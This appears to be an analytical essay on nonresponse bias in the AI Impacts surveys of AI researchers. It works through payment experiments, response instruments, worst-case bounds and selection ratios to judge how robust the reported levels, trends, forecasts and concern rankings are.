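If a survey team offers different payments to randomly chosen groups, the groups should hold the same opinions on average. A higher payment usually brings in more respondents. If the higher-paid group's answers differ from the lower-paid group's by more than chance would explain, willingness to respond is related to opinion, and at least one group's result is biased.

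The team can also work out what the extra respondents think. Let r₀ and p₀ be the response rate and the share holding a view at the lower payment, and r₁ and p₁ the same figures at the higher one. Respondents who hold the view make up r₀p₀ of the people invited in the first group and r₁p₁ in the second. The difference between these consists of extra respondents who hold the view, and the extra respondents as a whole make up r₁ − r₀ of the people invited. The share of them who hold the view is therefore

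e = (r₁p₁ − r₀p₀) / (r₁ − r₀).

Suppose 15% respond to the lower offer and 38% of them hold the view, while 25% respond to the higher offer and 33% of them hold it. Then e, the share of the extra respondents who hold the view, is (0.0825 − 0.057) / 0.10, or 25.5%. That is 12.5 points lower than the share among people who would have answered anyway, although the results for the two offers differ by only 5 points.

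This calculation assumes that payment does not change people's answers, and that everyone who would respond to the lower offer would also respond to the higher one. Neither assumption helps estimate the views of the 75% who turned down both offers or never saw them. If they think like the extra respondents, the share for everyone invited is 0.0825 + 0.75 × 0.255, or 27.4%. But if opinion keeps changing linearly as people become harder to persuade to respond, the estimate is minus 4.5%, which is impossible.

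### When higher payments made the bias worse

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, could check such extrapolations against official records, which showed the earnings and employment of everyone sampled, including people who ignored the survey. Statistics Norway ran their survey in spring 2020 to ask how the COVID-19 lockdown had affected people's work. It went to a random sample of 10,000 adults, 92% of them online, and offered the online group different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110.

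Offering a 7% or 10% chance of winning a prize raised the response rate from 45.7% to 51.6% but made the respondents less representative. Before the lockdown, those offered the prize earned 30% more than the population, compared with 18% more for those offered nothing. Weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. In the group with a 10% chance, weighting increased the error in the estimated rate of job loss from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

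The survey answers alone would have revealed the selection. In the group with no prize, 7.5% of respondents had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% in the group with the better chances. The formula for e gives (0.516 × 10.4% − 0.457 × 7.5%) / 0.059, or about 33%, close to the 31.9% that Dutz and colleagues calculated from unrounded figures. There was little sign that the prize changed people's answers, since 98% of answers about benefits matched the records, and this share hardly varied by prize.

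Extrapolating to nonrespondents failed badly, however. The extra respondents had earned about $6,800 a month, compared with $3,700 for people who answered without payment. Assuming that earnings kept rising with reluctance to respond gave estimates of the population average between $5,813 and $8,463, but the true average was $3,096.

Dutz and colleagues suggest that some nonrespondents see the invitation and decide that the offer is too small, while others never see it. Payment affects only the first group, who seem to have been busy people with good jobs. The second group probably had weaker ties to the labour market. A model that separated the two groups, and assumed that 40% of people had never seen an invitation, came much closer to the truth. Its range for average earnings after the lockdown was $2,342 to $3,546, and the true value was $2,981. Its range for earnings before the lockdown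 was still at least $1,000 too high.

The same distinction matters for ESPAI, because most people invited in 2023 never opened the survey. A larger payment could reveal the views of researchers who saw the offer and declined it, but those who don't read such emails may have quite different views.

### Randomised response instruments

Bailey uses the term "response instrument" for anything, such as payment, that affects whether people respond but not what they think. The survey Bailey analyses used an unusual instrument that discouraged people from responding.

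In March 2019, the polling company Ipsos contacted 3,573 members of its American panel. Those in the control group who logged in went straight to questions about politics. Those in the other group first chose between politics, sports, movies and health, and Bailey counts everyone who did not choose politics as a nonrespondent. The response rate was 61% in the control group and 22% in the other group.

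In each of the two groups, the analyst knows how many respondents hold the view and how many don't, which gives four numbers. The five unknowns are P and the response rates of people who hold the view and people who don't in each group. Bailey's method also assumes that the instrument changes the odds of responding by the same factor for people who hold the view and people who don't, which is enough to solve for P. In the example with response rates of 15% and 25%, the method gives P = 15%.

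| Assumption about people who did not respond to the higher offer | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% to 83.3% |
| They think like the extra respondents | 27.4% |
| Payment changes everyone's odds of responding by the same factor | 15.0% |
| Opinion changes in a straight line with reluctance | −4.5% |

Every row uses the same experiment, which clearly shows that people who hold the view are overrepresented, but not by how much.

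In the Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents said they were absolutely certain to vote in the next election. Conventional weighting lowered this to 75%, and Bailey's method lowered it to about 57%, which is closer to typical turnout. When he applied the method to approval of Donald Trump, there was no sign of selection nationally but a large effect among white Midwesterners, whose estimated approval was 58%, compared with 43% under conventional weights. Dutz's team checked its results in Norway against official records, but nobody could do that for these results.

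The choice of instrument is a weakness here. Letting people choose a topic other than politics probably deters those with little interest in politics most, who are also less likely to vote. The effect on the odds of response would then differ between voters and nonvoters, but the method assumes that it is the same for both. Bailey acknowledges that such an interaction can make the estimate worse than ordinary weighting, and recommends instruments unconnected to the survey's subject. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a blog post on the approach, quotes a comment by Shiro Kuriwaki, who welcomes randomised instruments but warns that "no leverage comes for free". Cash is a better instrument than a choice of topics, though it could still affect researchers with different views differently.

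### The 2023 payment pilot

AI Impacts has already run an experiment of this kind. Before the main 2023 survey, it assigned 5% of the addresses to receive $50 and another 5% to receive nothing, about 1,000 addresses each. It invited both groups on 11 October. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so Grace and colleagues decided to pay everyone, including people in the unpaid group. They invited the other 90% on 15 October.

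The best test of the effect of payment compares the answers the two pilot groups gave before the unpaid group heard about the $50. If AI Impacts assigned the addresses at random (the paper's only word for this is "assigned"), the groups differed only in the offer until then. Comparing the groups over the whole survey would also be fair, but less useful, because both ended up with the same offer. Comparing the unpaid group's early answers with its later ones would not be a fair test, because the people who answered later had also received more reminders.

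Grace and colleagues do not report response rates or answers for the two groups separately, and nobody else appears to have published the comparison. Making it would require only the answers, their dates and the original group assignments.

The pilot's result would be too imprecise to reveal a selection effect of 5 or 10 points, though it could reveal a very large one. Suppose that 5% of the unpaid group and 10% of the paid group had answered before the offer changed. With about 920 working addresses in each group, that would be 46 unpaid and 92 paid respondents. The margin of error would be about 17 points on the difference in their headline shares and about 24 points on the extra respondents' share. Using the main survey's first few days as a larger paid group would help a little, although those invitations went out on a Sunday and the pilot's went out on a Wednesday.

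A larger version would be easy to run in a future wave. If payment raises the response rate from 8% to 15%, offering no payment to a random fifth of the 18,459 addresses would let AI Impacts estimate the share of the extra respondents who give a particular answer to within about 8 points. AI Impacts would lose about 260 respondents but save money.

### Paying fewer people more

In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, lilly suggested instead inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and offering them $100 each. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, objected that this could cost $400,000, but lilly pointed out that only respondents would be paid. Even if the response rate doubled to 30%, which lilly thought unlikely, payments would total $120,000, less than AI Impacts had spent.

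Katja Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". lilly found a decrease hard to believe and asked whether it was statistically significant, but accepted that the higher payment might not have helped much. Grace gave no figures. A real decrease would violate the assumption, used in the formula for e, that a higher payment never deters anyone from responding. If $100 had no effect, there would be no extra respondents to learn from.

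lilly's plan would also achieve less than it seems to if AI Impacts used it as a replacement for the full survey. At a 30% response rate, the worst-case bounds are still 70 points apart. It would be more valuable alongside the full survey, with everyone else receiving $50. If the response rates were 30% and 15%, AI Impacts could estimate the extra respondents' headline share to within about 6 points. Paul Christiano supported a smaller, better-paid sample for this reason, as a way to measure nonresponse bias. Given what happened with $100, the higher payment would probably have to be well above that.

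### Early and late respondents

A cheaper check is to compare people who answered before any reminder with those who answered after one. Late respondents would have been nonrespondents if the survey had closed sooner, so they may resemble the people who never answered. AI Impacts could do this without collecting new data. In its 2022 survey, the response rate was 8% to 9% before reminders and about 17% after several, so around half of the respondents were late.

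*Selection in Surveys* provides a rare test of whether late respondents resemble nonrespondents. People in the Norwegian survey who answered only after a major reminder had earned $3,244 a month before the lockdown, compared with $3,746 for those who answered earlier without a prize. Nonrespondents had earned roughly $2,600, judging by the population average. Late respondents therefore differed from early ones in the same direction as nonrespondents did, but by less than half as much. The people attracted by the prize differed in the opposite direction. The share of people who lost a large part of their earnings in the lockdown was slightly lower among late respondents than early ones (12% against 13%), but it must have been at least 17% among nonrespondents. Someone with only the survey answers could not have known which of these comparisons to trust.

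*A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) presents a method for correcting estimates with data from ordinary follow-ups, using only respondents' answers. Any such correction must still assume something about how late respondents relate to people who never answer, and that opinions stay the same while the survey is open. Dutz and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable for facts about the past but less so for attitudes and beliefs. Changing opinions are a minor worry for ESPAI's main 2023 survey, which was open for only nine days.

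A more serious problem is that lateness isn't randomly assigned. Late respondents may be busier, more senior or in a different time zone, and any of these could explain a difference in their answers. AI Impacts could fix this by withholding all reminders from a random tenth of its addresses. At the 2022 rates, it would get about 150 fewer responses from 18,459 invitations, and the formula for e would then give the views of people who respond only when reminded. Many of them probably missed the first email, so offering a larger payment in it would have made no difference to them.

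## Whether trends and rankings survive nonresponse

Even if a survey can't establish how many AI researchers are worried, it might still show whether the number is rising or falling. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace lists consistency as one of ESPAI's strengths because asking almost identical questions each year lets the team "accurately report changes over time". If nonresponse biases every year's estimate by the same amount, the difference between years is still correct. But this requires the same kinds of people to be missing each time, and even then it holds only for some ways of measuring the change.

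### When the error cancels

The odds of a view among respondents are k times the odds among everyone invited, where k is the selection ratio. Let O₁ and O₂ be the odds among everyone invited in two different years, and k₁ and k₂ the selection ratios in those years. Dividing one survey's odds by the other's gives

respondents' odds ratio = (k₁ / k₂) × (O₁ / O₂).

If k was the same in both years, it cancels, and the odds ratio among respondents is correct for everyone invited.

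The headline share fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, so the odds fell by about a third, from 0.92 to 0.61. If k was the same in both years, the odds among everyone invited also fell by about a third, whether k was 0.5 or 5, but the fall in percentage points depends on k.

| k in both years | Headline share, 2022 | Headline share, 2023 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 55.1% | 9.8 points |
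| 1 (as published) | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 31.6% | 23.5% | 8.1 points |
| 3 | 23.5% | 17.0% | 6.6 points |
| 5 | 15.6% | 10.9% | 4.7 points |

If we assume nothing about k, a trend is even less certain than a level, because both surveys have missing answers. The 559 people who answered this question in 2022 were about 13% of those invited, so the worst-case bounds for that year are about 6% and 93%. Combined with the 2023 bounds, they allow any change from a fall of 88 percentage points to a rise of 85.

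### The fall from 48% to 38%

If opinions had not changed, k would need to have been 1.5 times as high in 2022 as in 2023 to produce the fall. It could have gone from 1.5 to 1, for example, or from 1 to 0.67. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 points, so chance could account for part of the fall but probably not all of it.

In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, while in 2023 it invited everyone it could reach from six venues. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out and two open letters about AI risk attracted many signatures. It is hard to tell whether these changes raised or lowered k. For instance, publicity about the 2022 results may have helped worried researchers recognise the survey in 2023. That would have raised k, and concern would then have fallen by more than the surveys measured.

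The new venues probably don't explain the fall from 48% to 38%. Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 58% had published at one of the two original venues. If 48% of them still held the headline view, only about 24% of the others could have held it for the total to be 38%. Grace and colleagues describe the two groups' opinions as similar, which makes a 24-point gap unlikely.

One can calculate the required change in k for other trends too.

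| Result among respondents | Earlier | Later | Change in k that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 48% (2022) | 38% (2023) | 1.5 times |
| AI safety research deserves more priority | 49% (2016) | 70% (2023) | 2.4 times |
| AI safety research deserves more priority | 68% (2022) | 70% (2023) | 1.1 times |
| Progress in their own area has sped up | 56% (2022) | 60% (2023) | 1.2 times |

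The long-term rise in support for safety research is the most robust of these trends. Only 167 people answered that question in 2016, but even if the true figure for such respondents was 57%, the top of its margin of error, k would still need to have risen by a factor of 1.8 to explain the increase. A slight change in the mix of respondents could easily explain the two smaller changes.

Support for safety research also offers a rough check on the fall in concern. If worried researchers had become less likely to answer in 2023, support should have fallen too, but it rose slightly. This is weak evidence because the expected fall may be too small to detect. If 85% of people with the headline view want more safety research, compared with 55% of everyone else, a drop in the headline share from 48% to 38% would reduce support by only 3 points, and the margin of error on the 2022 figure is nearly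 6 points.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The mean for extremely good outcomes fell too, so respondents had not simply become more optimistic. Opinions may have become more moderate, but the 2023 survey may also have kept more people without strong views, who would have lost interest in the 2022 survey.

### People who left the 2022 survey early

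A much larger share of respondents quit partway through in 2022 than in 2023. Of the 738 respondents in 2022, 536 (73%) finished, compared with 95% in 2023. According to AI Impacts, "finished" in 2023 appears to mean that someone saw the last question. The question about long-run outcomes has 559 answers from 2022, so 179 are missing, compared with 74 out of 2,778 in 2023.

Random assignment does not explain the missing answers. Grace and colleagues note that this question went to all participants, and more people answered it than finished the survey. They also report that over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it. If that figure covers the 2022 survey, at most 62 of the 179 people who did not answer this question saw it and skipped it, and the rest must have left the survey before reaching it.

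Worst-case bounds also work for item nonresponse, where r becomes the share of respondents who answered the question. For 2022, the lower bound is 0.757 × 48%, or 36.4%. Adding the 24.3% who did not answer gives the upper bound.

| Wave | Answers | All respondents | Published headline share | Bounds for all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 559 | 738 | 48% | 36% to 61% |
| 2023 | 2,704 | 2,778 | 38% | 37% to 40% |

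The ranges overlap, so the headline share among everyone who started the survey could have risen by as much as 3 points or fallen by as much as 24. These bounds leave out the much larger number of people who ignored the invitation.

The share among all 2022 respondents would be 38% only if 12 of the 179 people with missing answers held the headline view. That is 7%, compared with 48% of those who answered, and such a large gap seems unlikely. But if 24% of the 179 held the view, half the rate among those who answered, the 2022 share would be 42%, and the fall would be 4 points instead of 10. A change in k of about 1.2 would then be enough to explain the remaining fall.

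*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) had already reported the 48% figure, and also found that another 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%. Those two figures can be used to repeat, for 2022, the worst-case check that Grace later applied to the 2023 survey, in which the medians stay at 5% even if the people who left early were the least worried.

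The 2022 median is less robust to nonresponse. If all 179 missing people were less worried than everyone who answered, the median for all 738 would be the 34th percentile of the published answers. That value is above 0% and at most 5%, since only 25% of the answers were 0%. If the missing people were all more worried, the median would be at least 10%.

Even for 2023, the check is limited because Grace combined the three extinction questions "for simplicity". On the loss-of-control question alone, 49% of respondents gave less than 10%, so the 45th percentile must be below 10%, and the 10% median for that question would fail the same check.

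### The 13-year shift in forecasts

Respondents to the 2016 survey collectively gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues tested the shift from 2022 to 2023 among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities. After trimming the most extreme answers, they found a difference of 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4). The shift is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the test can't detect a change in the kind of researcher who responds.

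Here the paper does compare the old and new venues. In 2023, the forecasts of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed by only a quarter of a year from those of people who had not. The second group made up 42% of the people who opened the survey, so the expansion to new venues moved the combined date by about 0.1 years. On the related question of when machines will be able to do every occupation, the groups differed by 6.3 years, which would account for less than 3 years of the 48-year shift from 2164 to 2116.

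A different mix of regions can't explain all 13 years either. Even if none of the 2022 respondents had studied in Asia and all of the 2023 respondents had, the regional gap in forecasts would have moved the date by only about 11 years.

Other kinds of selection are harder to rule out, but they would have to be strong to explain the whole 13-year shift. If respondents and nonrespondents agreed in 2022, respondents in 2023 would have had to expect these machines about 15 years earlier than nonrespondents did (13 / 0.85, because 85% of the people invited did not answer). This estimate is only approximate, as with the regional weighting, but a new gap of that size seems much less likely than researchers changing their minds after a year of rapid progress.

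The shift also barely depends on the format of the question, although the dates themselves do.

| Format | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name years for fixed probabilities | 29 years | 17 years | 12 years sooner |
| Name probabilities for fixed years | 46 years | 34 years | 12 years sooner |

The 2022 figures come from Grace. In both waves, the second format put the date 17 years later, so the choice of format barely affects the shift between waves, although nobody knows which format is closer to what researchers believe.

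Smaller changes in the forecasts are less reliable. Across the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the expected date moved an average of one year earlier. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. In the paper's tests on people who named years, only seven of the 32 changes were statistically significant, all towards earlier dates. A new gap of 1.2 years between respondents and nonrespondents would produce the average shift.

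### Comparing question wordings

Comparisons between wordings have an advantage over comparisons between years because the software assigned the wordings at random to people who had already decided to take part. Whatever their reasons for taking part, the groups that saw each wording were alike on average, so the difference in their answers is a fair estimate of the wording's effect on respondents.

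Random assignment does not show what the wording would do to nonrespondents. If e is the effect of a wording among respondents and f its effect among nonrespondents, the effect on the average answer for everyone invited is

re + (1 − r)f.

With a response rate r of 15%, the format's 17-year effect among respondents contributes about 2.6 years to the overall effect. If the effect among nonrespondents was 25 years, the overall effect would be about 24 years, and if it was 5 years, the overall effect would be about 7. The overall effect would disappear only if the format made nonrespondents' answers 3 years earlier. That would be odd, since the same format produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

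Nonresponse is therefore much less likely to change the effect's direction than its size. People who have thought little about the future of AI may be easier to sway, and they may be more common among nonrespondents. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question changed. They suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from such large swings, but that is a guess about both respondents and nonrespondents.

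Even the direction of small wording effects is uncertain. In 2023, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction from loss of control, but only 47% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI advances of any kind. This 4-point difference is illogical, since the broader question includes loss of control, and it is within the margin of error. It would vanish for everyone invited if the share among nonrespondents were 0.7 points lower for loss of control than for AI advances in general.

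### Ranking the worries

AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents in 2023 how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. These five had the largest shares answering "substantial" or "extreme".

| Scenario | Share of respondents | Share of everyone invited if k = 2 | No longer a majority if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 75% | 6.1 |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion | 79% | 65% | 3.8 |
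| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools | 73% | 57% | 2.7 |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI for control | 73% | 57% | 2.7 |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 55% | 2.4 |

The claim that most researchers see false information as a serious concern is one of the survey's safest. For it to be wrong, people with that concern would have to be more than six times as likely to respond as people without it. All five majorities would remain if people who held the view were twice as likely to respond as people who didn't (k = 2), but the majority giving at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome would disappear at k = 1.37.

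Dividing every scenario's odds by the same k leaves their ranking unchanged. Two scenarios swap places only if their values of k differ enough. False information would fall behind manipulation of public opinion if its k were more than 1.6 times as high, and behind inequality if its k were more than 2.5 times as high. In the middle of the list, inequality would move ahead of authoritarian control if the k for authoritarian control were only 1.1 times as high.

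Those middle ranks are unstable even among respondents. Inequality moves ahead of dangerous groups when the scenarios are ranked by "extreme" concern alone, but false information and manipulation are the top two under both measures.

Critics of ESPAI usually suspect that people worried about an AI catastrophe were especially keen to answer. If so, k would be higher for the scenario in which a powerful AI has badly set goals than for false information, and correcting for this would increase false information's lead over that scenario at the top of the list. Correcting for an excess of pessimists would also enlarge the 68% majority of respondents who considered good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones. That majority would disappear if optimists were more than 2.1 times as likely to respond as everyone else, but this is the opposite of the suspected bias.

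Surveys of the public give some outside support. Grace and colleagues cite a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans in which misleading video and audio deepfakes were the most common concern about AI, at 85%. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of about 2,000 registered voters, roughly 80% considered AI-generated misinformation an important concern. The public may think differently from AI researchers, but neither poll depended on which researchers answered AI Impacts' email.

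### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results gives the number of respondents (1,580) but not the number invited, the response rate or a headline share. It also calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since 2,778 people took part in 2023. The AI Impacts FAQ mentions "tens of thousands" of people in connection with the 2024 invitations, which allows a rough estimate of the response rate.

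| People invited in 2024 (assumed) | Response rate | Width of the worst-case bounds | Bounds if the headline share was again 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7.9% | 92 points | 3% to 95% |
| 30,000 | 5.3% | 95 points | 2% to 97% |

On either assumption, the response rate was at most about half the 2023 rate. The lower rate leaves more room for k to have changed between the waves, though it does not necessarily make the answers less representative.

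The calculation with k requires a headline share but not a response rate. If opinions stayed the same after 2023 and k rose or fell by a factor of up to 1.5, which is the change needed to explain the fall from 2022 to 2023, the 2024 headline share could be anywhere from 29% to 48%. A share outside that range would be better evidence that researchers had changed their minds than one inside it.

The announcement's title describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecasts moved earlier again. A lower response rate alone could explain very little of such a move. If respondents in both waves expected high-level machine intelligence 10 years earlier than nonrespondents, a drop in the response rate from 15% to 8% would bring the published date forward by only about 0.7 years. A larger shift would require a real change in opinion, a wider gap between respondents and nonrespondents,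 or both.
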